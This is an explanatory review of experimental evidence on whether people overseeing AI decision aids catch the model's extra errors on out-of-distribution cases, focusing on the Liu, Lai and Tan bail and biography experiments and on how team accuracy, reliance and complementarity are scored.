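# Human-AI Team Accuracy on Out-of-Distribution Cases: The Experimental Evidence

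## Why shifted cases are a test of human oversight

An AI decision aid is a model that gives a person a prediction about a case but leaves the decision to them. For example, a judge deciding on bail may see a risk forecast for the defendant, and a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, and it applies the patterns in those cases to new ones. Its accuracy usually falls when the new cases differ from the old ones, so researchers have begun to test whether the person making the decision catches the extra errors.

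Many institutions keep a person in charge to catch the mistakes a model makes on unusual cases. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) cites work arguing that, for ethical and legal reasons, people should make the final decision in fields such as criminal justice and medical diagnosis. Human oversight here means that a person reviews the system's output and can overrule it. That person has fairly little to correct on routine cases, where the model is most accurate, and more on unusual ones.

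A common summary of the research is that the benefit of teaming people with AI shrinks or even reverses on out-of-distribution cases. Whether that is true depends on whether the team is compared with the AI alone or with the person alone, because a team can do worse than the AI and still do better than the unaided person.

### The aid and the person

Liu and colleagues built one of their tasks from US Department of Justice records of defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009. Participants read a short profile listing a defendant's gender, age, race, prior arrests, prior convictions, any earlier failure to appear in court, and type of offence. They must judge whether the defendant will violate the terms of pretrial release, either by missing a court date or by being arrested again before trial. A model also predicts yes or no. In the versions of the experiment with live assistance, the screen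 shows this prediction and colours each profile entry according to the answer it supports, and the participant then makes the final decision. The model stays the same throughout and does not learn from the participant.

Other experiments collect two answers per case. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first on their own and then again with the AI's advice. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A final decision that differs from the advice is an override.

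Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when people decide with an AI's advice. A team achieves complementarity, or complementary performance, when it is more accurate than both the AI alone and the person alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) treats this as the ideal condition for deploying such a team. It is demanding because someone who is less accurate than the model overall must still identify the cases on which to overrule it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that no one can check for complementarity while the decisions are being made, because the comparison requires the correct answers.

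Complementarity also depends on where the errors fall. If the person is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, choosing between their answers cannot correct those cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, treat this as a key factor in their theoretical analysis and show that when the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, so that one party tends to err high where the other errs low, the decision maker can follow strategies that guarantee an improvement. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, apply the same idea to oversight. If people and AI make different kinds of errors, combining their judgments might give robust oversight even of systems that outperform people on average.

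People can misuse an AI's advice by accepting it when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). A participant who copies every prediction never underrelies, but the team is then only as accurate as the AI. Ignoring every prediction prevents overreliance, but the participant then gets no benefit from the AI. Researchers want appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

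### Familiar and shifted cases

An in-distribution case comes from the same population as the model's training data. An out-of-distribution case, or shifted case, comes from a population that those data covered thinly or not at all. Suppose developers fit the bail model only to defendants aged 25 or over, and a court then uses it for younger ones. Liu and colleagues simulated this situation by dividing their data by age. A 19-year-old defendant is out-of-distribution for this model, but the same defendant could be in-distribution for a model trained on different data.

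The age example is a covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. The cartoons look unlike anything in the training set, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". In the bail example, the relation stays the same because the developers sorted people by age alone, and age is one of the entries in the profile. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, states the general rule that selecting cases by their features alone does not change the link between features and outcome. The sorting therefore doesn't change how likely a 19-year-old with no convictions is to miss a court date, even though the training data contain no such person.

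A model can perform worse on shifted cases even when the relation it is supposed to capture has not changed. *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2016) explains that standard methods minimise the average error over the training cases, so the fit is good where those cases are plentiful and can be poor elsewhere. As an invented example, a clean record could be a strong sign of reliability among older defendants, since they have had decades in which they could have acquired a criminal record. A 19-year-old has had about a year of adult life, so a clean record would be weaker evidence. A model fitted only to the older group would give both records the same weight, because its training data contained no young defendants to correct the error.

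The age split is a severe version of the problem. The sparse-filtering paper's strict definition of covariate shift assumes that the training and test populations span the same range of inputs and differ only in how common each input is. A sharp cut at age 25 breaks that assumption, so the model has to extrapolate to ages for which it has no training data.

*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) lists two kinds of shift besides covariate shift: prior probability shift, in which the answers themselves become more or less common, and concept shift, in which the relation between input and answer changes. Concept shift would occur if, say, a court began to send text-message reminders and defendants with the same profiles as before became more likely to appear. Under covariate shift, what an experienced overseer knows about young defendants remains true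 and could in principle make up for the gap in the model's data, but under concept shift the overseer's experience may be out of date as well.

### Why a random split flatters the AI

Researchers usually split one dataset at random, fit the model to most of it and test the model on the rest. This is a sensible way to catch a model that has merely memorised its training cases. But a random split puts every kind of defendant in both parts in roughly the same proportions, so a pattern in one part will nearly always appear in the other. Liu and colleagues call this a "best-case scenario for AI".

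Randomly splitting a dataset also leaves misleading patterns in both the training and test data. *Identifying the Context Shift* connects incomplete benchmarks with shortcut learning, in which a model depends on a cue that predicts the answer in one dataset but not reliably in others. If nearly every dog in a photo collection is standing on grass, then grass predicts "dog" as well in the held-out photos as in the training photos. The flaw shows up only when the model is tested on photos that break the pattern, such as one of a cat on a lawn.

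A random split leaves the person working with the model few errors to correct. Bansal and colleagues make this criticism of earlier experiments, in which the AI was often so much more accurate than the participants that they had little room to improve on its decisions. If an AI is right on 90 cases out of 100, overriding it can only do harm on those 90 and might help on the other ten.

The other consequence is that many of those ten errors are probably hard for a person to catch. The model made them even though the training data held plenty of similar cases, in many instances probably because the recorded facts do not settle the outcome. No one can tell from seven entries which of two defendants with identical profiles will skip a hearing. A person has a better chance of catching an error when the model applies a pattern to a group it does not fit, but a random split removes most errors of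 that kind before the experiment begins.

Liu and colleagues offer this argument to explain a disappointing pattern in earlier experiments. On tasks such as predicting reoffending and detecting fake reviews, AI advice made people more accurate than they were unaided, but the teams seldom beat the AI alone. If the choice of test cases partly explains this pattern, then it is weaker evidence against human oversight than it appears.

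A random split gives a valid estimate of an aid's accuracy when the aid will serve the same population that supplied its training data. The estimate can be wrong for a different population. He and colleagues note that users in practice often face data from unknown distributions, and that a system's "stated accuracy", measured on a fixed test set, is then a poor guide to how far they should trust it. A court that knows its aid is right 85 percent of the time on defendants over 25 still doesn't know how accurate it is on younger defendants.

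### Two opposed expectations

There are respectable reasons to expect people to do well on shifted cases, and equally respectable reasons to expect them to do badly.

The hopeful view is that people correct the model where it fails, because they know things it does not. Out-of-distribution is defined by training data, and Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, observe that people have no finite, controlled training set. They learn from a lifetime of varied experience. A participant who has never thought about bail has still known some 19-year-olds, and a child who has seen only real cats will probably recognize a cartoon one. The person may also know facts about the individual case that never reached the algorithm, which is the starting point of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

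Liu and colleagues adopted this view as their hypothesis. They predicted that people would accept wrong advice less often on shifted cases than on familiar ones, and that the team's accuracy would come closer to that of the AI alone, or even exceed it. They also expected people to reject more correct advice on shifted cases, because a model may reach the right answer there through a pattern that makes no sense to a human.

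On the pessimistic view, people rely on an AI aid most where it is weakest, because cases that are unusual for the model are often hard for people too, and people rely more on advice when they find a case hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues analysed data on people recognising objects in distorted images, and found that accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on undistorted images in 58 of 65 distortion conditions. In the most extreme conditions, people did no better than chance. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) report three preregistered online experiments in which participants relied more on algorithmic advice as the task became more difficult, even after controlling for the quality of the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with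 visual puzzles. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42 percent lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer.

Each step in this argument is less certain than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues had 27 participants in that study and describe the analysis as exploratory. Bogert and colleagues also found, somewhat reassuringly, that people discounted inaccurate advice more heavily when it was attributed to an algorithm than to a crowd of peers. Both studies examine difficulty, which is different from distance to a model's training data.

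The image evidence has its own limit, because blurring a photograph removes information for both the person and the model, whereas a young defendant's profile is as complete as an older one's. Much of the disagreement between the two views seems to depend on whether the feature that makes a case unusual for the model also removes the information a person needs to judge it.

Both views assume that people treat shifted cases differently from familiar ones, but people may not. *Warnings and Endorsements* starts from the hypothesis that people adjust an AI's predictions by too similar an amount on typical and atypical data points. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes a related habit, in which people average their own estimate with the algorithm's and keep the same weights whether or not they know something useful. Such habits would let more errors through when the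 AI errs more often, even if people trusted it no more than before. For example, someone who accepts 80 percent of all advice, right or wrong, lets eight errors through if the AI errs on ten cases in 100, and 32 if it errs on 40.

### Which experiments count

To separate these possibilities, researchers need an experiment that gives people the same task and the same aid on familiar and shifted cases, and records their decisions on each group separately. Pooling the two groups can hide a drop in accuracy on shifted cases. If 90 of 100 test cases are familiar and team accuracy drops by 20 percentage points on the other ten, overall accuracy drops by only two points. Robustness tests that involve only the model measure how often it makes errors, but not whether people catch them. Trust questionnaires record only what people report, and someone who reports distrust may still accept the model's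 prediction.

Liu and colleagues used the required design. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases, and one group worked without AI assistance for comparison. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), published the same year, studied people's reliance on machine learning models under covariate shift. Liu and colleagues describe it as a study of people who are aware of the shift. That awareness could plausibly change behaviour a good deal, since a user who knows that the model has no data on teenagers has a reason to doubt it that isn't shown on the screen. Experiments that separate familiar from shifted cases have had mixed results.

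## Building a fair set of familiar and shifted cases

Some of that disagreement may arise because researchers made their shifted cases in different ways, which affects what a fall in accuracy can mean. Ideally, the AI does worse on the shifted cases because they are unfamiliar to it, while people working alone find them about as hard as the familiar ones. Few constructed test sets come close to this, and some studies assume it without checking.

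### Ways to make a case unfamiliar

The simplest method is to withhold a range of one attribute from training, as Liu and colleagues did with defendants' ages. The cases involve real people with known outcomes, and the researcher knows exactly which group was missing from training. But performance doesn't always drop on a withheld group. Byun and Wilder tested a formula for combining human and AI forecasts by fitting it to every topic but one and applying it to the one left out. On questions about prices, the formula fitted to the other topics had a lower error than a version fitted to price questions, perhaps because it was fitted to more data.

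Cutting the training data at age 25 forces the model to extrapolate, whereas withholding ages 30 to 35 would require it only to interpolate, which is usually easier. Researchers can also vary how far outside the training range a case lies. *Warnings and Endorsements* includes an experiment on "fringeliers", cases with values just outside that range, which a user could easily mistake for familiar ones.

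With images, researchers can add distortion. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, took 1,200 photographs of everyday objects and animals and applied four levels of noise to each, which gave 4,800 images. Each photograph's content stays the same across noise levels, so differences in what the photographs show can't explain a fall in accuracy. Working without help, 145 participants sorted the images into 16 categories, and their accuracy fell as the noise increased. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reused 80 of the photographs at the two highest noise levels and found the same pattern within individual images.

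Noise can reduce a model's accuracy much more than people's. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), a small amount of noise cut the accuracy of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, from 89.91 to 44.02 percent, while the accuracy of five human observers fell only from 80.50 to 75.13 percent. Light distortion like this is close to ideal for testing oversight, because the AI makes many new errors that a person could still catch.

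Noisy images are out-of-distribution only for a model that hasn't trained on them. Steyvers and colleagues retrained versions of their five classifiers on the noisy images, some for up to ten passes through the data. The noise was then familiar to those versions, though the images were still hard. They did this to vary the classifiers' accuracy, and they combined human and machine answers statistically, without showing anyone the AI's advice. A new experiment could use the same materials to show participants the same image with advice from either the original or the retrained classifier. This would change the image's familiarity to the AI while keeping its difficulty for participants constant.

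A harsher method is to include classes the model has never seen. *Implementation of deep learning in liver pathology optimizes diagnosis of benign lesions* describes a model trained on only two kinds of malignant tumour and therefore unable to recognise any other kind. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will be wrong on every such case. These cases cleanly test whether people notice that none of the AI's answers fits, provided the screen lets them give an answer outside the list. They can't measure underreliance, because the AI is never right. This method also goes beyond covariate shift, since the set of possible answers has changed.

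The most realistic method is to test the model at a new site or on a new population. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, trained a model to distinguish two types of liver cancer on slides from a public collection, then tested it on 80 slides from Stanford University Medical Center. Accuracy was 88.5 percent on 26 held-out slides from the original collection and 84.2 percent on the Stanford slides. This is weak evidence that accuracy fell, because with only 26 slides the confidence interval for the first figure runs from 71 to 96 percent. The input also changed: the model judged randomly chosen patches of the original slides, whereas the pathologists chose the patches from the Stanford slides.

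That study was more careful in how it tested the pathologists. Eleven pathologists read all 80 Stanford slides with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart, so their aided and unaided accuracy can be compared on the same cases. But they read no slides from the original collection, so the study can't show whether they used the AI's advice differently on unfamiliar slides.

Cases from a new site can also be harder for people. When *Evaluation of a Deep Neural Network for Automated Classification of Colorectal Polyps* moved to slides from outside institutions, agreement fell for the pathologists as well as for the model. The model was right on 87.0 percent of the outside slides and the local pathologists on 86.6 percent, so it is unclear how much of the model's decline came from unfamiliarity and how much from slides that were difficult for everyone.

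### The design of Liu, Lai and Tan

Liu and colleagues withheld a range of one attribute in each of three datasets. ICPSR contains the bail records from the previous section. The team removed incomplete records and defendants who were under 18 or not released before trial. To protect privacy, they then kept only defendants whose profiles exactly matched at least two others, which left 40,551. COMPAS has 7,214 defendants, and the task is to use each defendant's sex, age, race, prior crimes, charge degree and juvenile record to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. BIOS consists of short online biographies, from which participants guess the person's profession. The team narrowed it from 29 professions to the five that a classifier confused most (psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor), leaving 205,360 biographies.

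They set three criteria for the attribute used to divide each dataset:

- The split had to make sense to a person. Dividing biographies by their number of punctuation marks would not.
- The AI had to be less accurate on one side of the split than on the other. Gender failed here, with a difference of only 1 percentage point in ICPSR and 3 in BIOS.
- The attribute's values had to be spread fairly smoothly. Prior convictions failed because so many defendants had none.

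Age met the criteria in ICPSR and COMPAS, and biography length met them in BIOS. The researchers sorted each dataset by its attribute into ten bins of equal size. The third criterion matters here because, if they had sorted by prior convictions, the first two bins would both have contained only people with none, and a split between them would have separated nothing. They then chose which bins to treat as familiar. For ICPSR they tried a cut near age 30, a middle band from 25 to 36, and everyone aged 25 or over, and picked the last because it produced the largest gap in AI accuracy. The familiar cases were defendants aged at least 25 in ICPSR and at least 26 in COMPAS, and biographies of at least 281 characters in BIOS.

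The model was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each input a weight, adds the weights up and predicts according to the total. The inputs are the profile entries for defendants and the individual words for biographies. Liu and colleagues chose a linear model partly because it is easier to explain to participants. The team trained it on 70 percent of the cases in the familiar bins and used another 10 percent to tune its settings. The remaining 20 percent became the familiar test cases, and the shifted test cases came from the withheld bins.

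They also balanced the labels in every bin of the test set. In the two recidivism tasks, half the defendants had the bad outcome, so guessing is 50 percent accurate on both sides of the split. This keeps a difference in base rates (how common each outcome is) from being mistaken for a difference in skill. It also makes the test less realistic, since younger and older defendants may well violate their terms at different rates, which a real overseer would have to take into account. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats such imbalance as a separate influence on reliance.

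From each side the team drew 180 cases at random, and these two pools supplied each participant's ten familiar and ten shifted cases. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first went through a short training phase and then made their 20 predictions. Six conditions varied the help they had in each phase:

| Condition | Help in training | Help while predicting |
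|---|---|---|
| None/None | None | None |
| Static/None | Static | None |
| Interactive/None | Interactive | None |
| Static/Static | Static | Static |
| Interactive/Static | Interactive | Static |
| Interactive/Interactive | Interactive | Interactive |

Static help shows the AI's prediction with coloured highlights. Interactive help also lets participants change a profile, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changes. Each condition had 216 people, for a total of 1,296 per task, so each case received about 12 judgments per condition. Only the last three conditions gave participants AI advice during the test. Static/None and Interactive/None test whether people can learn the model's patterns in training and then apply them without help.

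### A gap chosen for its size

Liu and colleagues wanted a large difference in AI accuracy so that any difference in human behaviour would be visible. They chose the split that maximised the accuracy difference, then used whichever of five random seeds (starting points for the random draw) gave the largest gap between the two samples. Seeking a large gap is reasonable for a first experiment, but readers can infer little about shifts in ordinary use from its size.

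Choosing the seed is more troubling than choosing the split, because it can widen the measured gap by luck rather than by selecting groups that really differ. By a rough calculation, with 180 cases on each side and accuracies like those in the recidivism tasks, the measured gap has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the largest of five independent draws will on average exceed the true gap by about six points. The paper's appendix confirms the direction of this error for ICPSR, where the sampled familiar cases were easier for the AI than the full test set.

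The selection affects the study's main comparison, the team's accuracy minus the AI's on the same cases. If the AI did unusually well on the familiar sample, the team will look worse by comparison, unless people also found those cases easy or followed the AI's advice throughout. The selection therefore favours the study's main finding, that teams fell short of the AI by less on shifted cases. Averaging over all five seeds would have avoided the problem.

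### Unfamiliar to the AI or hard for everyone?

One group in each task worked without AI, so their results can be used to check whether the shifted cases were also harder for people. The figures below are percentages correct, and the AI's are for the cases that the unaided group saw.

| Task | AI, familiar | AI, shifted | Unaided people, familiar | Unaided people, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 68.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 55.9 |
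| COMPAS | 65.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| BIOS | 84.1 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 68.4 |

In both recidivism tasks, unaided people did about five points worse on the younger defendants. These participants had never seen the training data, so its gaps can't explain their difficulty. A likelier reason is that young defendants have short histories, which makes prediction harder for anyone. The same cause probably explains some of the AI's 13.4-point drop in ICPSR. A drop in a team's accuracy on these cases therefore doesn't by itself show that its oversight of the AI got worse.

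In BIOS, by contrast, people were 4.9 points more accurate on short biographies while the AI was 7.5 points less accurate, so it is the cleaner test of a shift that lowers only the AI's accuracy. It is not obvious why people would find short biographies easier, and Liu and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that short biographies may leave readers less sure of the answer.

Some studies assume a level of human accuracy on the shifted cases instead of measuring it. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) simulated a shift by training a model on one set of digit images, MNIST, and testing it on another, SVHN, and assumed that people would read both about equally well. That is plausible for digits, but a small experiment can be enough to measure human accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard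 collection of small images, and compared people's accuracy on the hardest images in the old and new sets. It found no drop on the new ones.

Another check is to retrain the model on a mix that includes data from the shifted population. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, compares a model trained this way with the ordinary model on the same shifted cases. If the retrained model does much better, the cases were learnable and the ordinary model did poorly because they were unfamiliar. On a satellite-image task, accuracy in the lowest-scoring region was 32.3 percent for the ordinary model and 48.6 percent for the retrained one.

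The same check can also rule out a shift as the cause of low accuracy. *WILDS* reports an analysis of pedestrian stops by New York police, in which a model predicted whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training on the worst-served groups did not narrow the differences. The likely cause was noisier data for those groups, possibly as a result of biased policing. The bail task is similar enough to raise the same concern. The check there would be to train a model on defendants under 25 and test it on the same 180 shifted cases. If it also scored about 55 percent, the low accuracy would come from the seven profile entries, not the missing age group.

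Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a finer breakdown. Their example is a model that predicts whether people are employed, which is 70 percent accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. Call the training population P, the new population Q, and the kinds of case common in both S. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on cases with features x in each population, and let E stand for an average over the population named beside it. The rise in error is then the sum of three parts:

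1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] is the part due to familiar but harder cases. Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found difficult in West Virginia.
2. E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] is the part due to a changed relation between features and outcome. People with the same features may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland.
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] is the part due to cases that were rare or absent in training.

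The method needs cases that occur in both populations, and a sharp age cutoff leaves none. One could leave age out and match defendants on the other six features, since Cai and colleagues allow the comparison to use a subset. Any effect of age would then count towards the second part.

A fall in AI accuracy can come from the scoring. Models routinely do worse on ImageNetV2, a later test set for the large image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) re-scored 315 networks and traced much of the drop to images with more than one valid label. Accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 14 percent under the usual rule, which accepts one label per image, but by between 0 and 6 percent under a measure that accounts for all the valid labels. In a study of oversight, the same flaw would mean that people who accepted a valid answer could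 be counted as overrelying on the AI.

### What a sharp split leaves out

The familiar and shifted sets in Liu and colleagues' design do not overlap. A defendant aged 24 is out-of-distribution and one aged 25 is not, although the model probably treats them almost alike, and the 24-year-old counts the same as an 18-year-old. Real shifts are usually more gradual, as when a population changes over months or a new hospital shares most of its patient types with the old one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. Cases close to the boundary may be the ones where a user has the least reason to suspect a problem, though Liu and colleagues argue that they may not be interesting to study. The privacy rule in ICPSR narrows the test further because it removed every defendant with a rare combination of entries, so the shifted cases are young people with otherwise common profiles.

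Crowdworkers stood in for judges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers lack relevant experience and that judges might perform differently with the AI, though they note that judges find the task hard too. Judges are also more likely to know about young defendants, and the hopeful view of oversight depends on that knowledge.

The six conditions also lack a useful comparison condition in which people see AI predictions with no explanation. Everyone who saw a live prediction also saw at least the coloured highlights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. If people accept a wrong prediction about a 19-year-old, they may be deferring to the AI, or the highlights may have persuaded them. Liu and colleagues refer readers to earlier studies for that comparison, but they also say that earlier work had not examined how distribution type affects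 people's agreement with the AI.

### A checklist for a shifted test set

- Did the AI's accuracy actually fall, by more than the sampling error on both sets, and under a scoring rule that accepts every valid answer?
- Did the researchers fix the split and the sample before looking at the AI's results? If not, do they report the gap for the alternatives?
- Did people without the AI judge the same familiar and shifted cases, and how much did their accuracy change?
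- Does a model trained on the shifted population do better on those cases? If it doesn't, they are probably just hard to predict.
- Are there cases near the boundary as well as far from it, with results by distance?
- Does the mix of outcomes match the setting in which people would use the aid, or did the researchers balance it?
- Did some participants see the AI's prediction without an explanation?

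## Choosing the baseline and scoring the team

Once a study has its familiar and shifted cases, it needs a baseline to compare the team's accuracy with. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tabulates earlier experiments in which people received AI advice with explanations. In one of them, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. The team was 23.5 percentage points more accurate than unaided people and 12.4 points less accurate than the AI.

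### Three scores for one team

Let T be the team's accuracy, p the accuracy of the AI alone and h the accuracy of people working without it, all on the same cases.

- The gain over the AI is T − p.
- The gain over the unaided person is T − h.
- The complementarity score is T minus the larger of p and h, so a team with complementarity scores above zero.

The team's gain over the AI matters to an institution deciding whether to let the AI run alone, while its gain over unaided people matters to one deciding whether to give its staff the AI. Where the law requires a judge to decide, the AI can't run alone, so the relevant comparison is with unaided judges. A team can also beat the AI on out-of-distribution cases and still be of little use if the AI does no better than chance on them.

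Researchers use the same words for different scores. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls a team's gain over the unaided person "human augmentation" and reserves "human-AI synergy" for teams that beat both the person and the AI working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a synergy of 16 to 24 points, but that figure is the gain over people working alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines complementarity as beating the AI, with no reference to the unaided person.

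Many experiments never measure the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments that measured the AI alone may differ from the rest in other ways, but their 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

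### Why the gap to the AI can close by itself

In a task with two possible answers, team accuracy depends on three quantities. One is p. The others are a, the share of the AI's correct predictions that the person's final answer agrees with, and w, the share of its wrong predictions that the person agrees with. A person who rejects a wrong prediction must give the right answer, because only one other answer exists. Therefore:

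T = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − w)

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding. The team beats the AI when people fix more wrong predictions than they spoil correct ones, which means that (1 − p)(1 − w) must exceed p(1 − a). Rearranged, the condition is:

(1 − w)/(1 − a) > p/(1 − p)

A team can be more accurate than its AI alone only if people reject wrong predictions at a higher rate than correct ones, and the ratio of those two rates must exceed the number of correct predictions the AI makes for each wrong one. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time makes four correct predictions per error, so people must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong prediction as a correct one, which is hard when they don't know which predictions are wrong.

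The overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether people follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it on seven. If the person overrides the three errors, all ten final decisions are correct. If the three overrides fall on correct predictions, only four are. Someone who overrides 30 percent of predictions at random will average 58 percent accuracy, well below the AI's 70 percent.

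This invented example keeps people's behaviour fixed while the AI gets worse. People agree with 75 percent of correct predictions (a = 0.75) and 60 percent of wrong ones (w = 0.60), so they are 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong prediction as a correct one. The AI is right on 68.4 percent of familiar cases and 55 percent of shifted ones, as it was in Liu and colleagues' bail task.

In 1,000 familiar cases, people spoil 171 correct predictions and fix about 126 wrong ones. The team is right on 63.9 percent, about 4.5 points below the AI. In 1,000 shifted cases, the AI makes fewer correct predictions and more errors, so people spoil about 138 and fix 180. The team is right on 59.3 percent, about 4.3 points above the AI. The team is now more accurate than the AI, although nobody in this example has noticed the shift and the team's own accuracy has fallen by almost five points.

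The same thing happens with other values of a and w. The formula for T gives:

T − p = (1 − w) − p(2 − a − w)

Since a and w can't exceed 1, a fall in p always moves this difference in the team's favour if behaviour stays the same, unless people copy every prediction. Liu and colleagues use the gain over the AI as their main measure, but they note that the gap could shrink just because the AI becomes less accurate. In their study, for example, participants who saw no predictions went from 7.5 points behind the AI on familiar bail cases to 0.9 points ahead on shifted ones.

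A fairer test would use a and w from the familiar cases to predict the team's gain over the AI on the shifted cases, then compare that prediction with the actual gain. In the example above, the predicted gain is 4.3 points. A team that scored only two points above the AI would have closed the gap but still handled the advice worse on shifted cases than on familiar ones.

The formula needs another factor when there are more than two possible answers, as in Liu and colleagues' biography task, which has five professions. Rejecting a wrong prediction then helps only if the person picks the right replacement, and someone who rightly rejects "surgeon" may wrongly choose "physician". If c is the share of such rejections that end in the correct answer, the second part of the sum becomes (1 − p)(1 − w)c. With c at one half, the team in the example would be right on only 50.3 percent of the shifted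 cases, almost five points below the AI.

### Why the gain over the unaided person can shrink

The gain over the unaided person depends on how much the advice helps when it is right and how much it harms when it is wrong. Let g be the number of points by which advice raises people's accuracy on cases the AI gets right, and l the number of points by which it lowers their accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong. Then:

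T − h = p·g − (1 − p)·l

The gain is zero when p equals l/(g + l). Below that break-even accuracy, people would do better without the aid. This formula, unlike the one for T, holds for any number of possible answers.

When a task has only two possible answers, g and l are also the changes in agreement with the AI that the advice produces. People working alone agree with a wrong AI whenever they make the same mistake. If they do so on 50 percent of its errors, and people who see the advice agree on 60 percent, the advice accounts for only ten percentage points of the agreement. Without an unaided group, a researcher would attribute all 60 percent to overreliance.

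To extend the invented example, suppose unaided people are right on 65 percent of the cases the AI gets right and 50 percent of those it gets wrong. Then g and l are both ten points, and the break-even accuracy is 50 percent. The table adds a more severe shift, in which the AI is right on 40 percent of cases. It gives accuracies as percentages and differences in points, with the differences calculated before rounding.

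| AI | Unaided people | Team | Gain over the AI | Gain over the unaided person | Complementarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4 | 60.3 | 63.9 | −4.5 | +3.7 | −4.5 |
| 55.0 | 58.3 | 59.3 | +4.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 40.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | +14.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

As the AI gets worse, the team's gain over the AI rises and its gain over the unaided person falls. If behaviour stays fixed, the common summary that the benefit of teaming shrinks or reverses out of distribution is therefore right only for the gain over the unaided person. The baseline for the complementarity score switches from the AI to the person partway down the table. The team achieves complementarity in the middle row only because the AI has become worse than the people it advises, but a paper that reported only this score could present that row as a success for human oversight.

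### Break-even points in a real experiment

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* provides measured values for the same calculation. Bansal and colleagues had crowdworkers classify 50 book reviews or 50 beer reviews as positive or negative, or answer 20 four-option logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They selected the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly 84 percent, close to unaided people's accuracy in a pilot study. The AI was right on 65 percent of the LSAT questions. Teams beat both the AI and the unaided group on all three tasks.

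Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed these data, which cover 283 people working alone and 1,338 who saw the AI's answer and its confidence, usually with an explanation. They split the cases by whether the AI was right. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are percentages correct, g and l are in percentage points, and the last column is l/(g + l), calculated from their results.

| Task | AI | Unaided people | Team | Help when the AI is right (g) | Harm when it is wrong (l) | Break-even AI accuracy |
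|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84.0 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 6.3 | 10.9 | about 63% |
| Beer reviews | 84.0 | 81.5 | 88.9 | 11.3 | 13.2 | about 54% |
| LSAT | 65.0 | 58.2 | 69.3 | 24.7 | 14.2 | about 37% |

The AI was wrong on 23 cases across the three tasks, and teams did worse than unaided people on every one of them, so all of the benefit came from cases the AI got right. On the book reviews, a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy more than a correct one raised it, so the AI has to be right nearly two times in three to improve accuracy overall. On the LSAT questions, correct advice helped so much that the AI would improve overall accuracy even if it were wrong more often than right.

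*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar balance in a legal task. Reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

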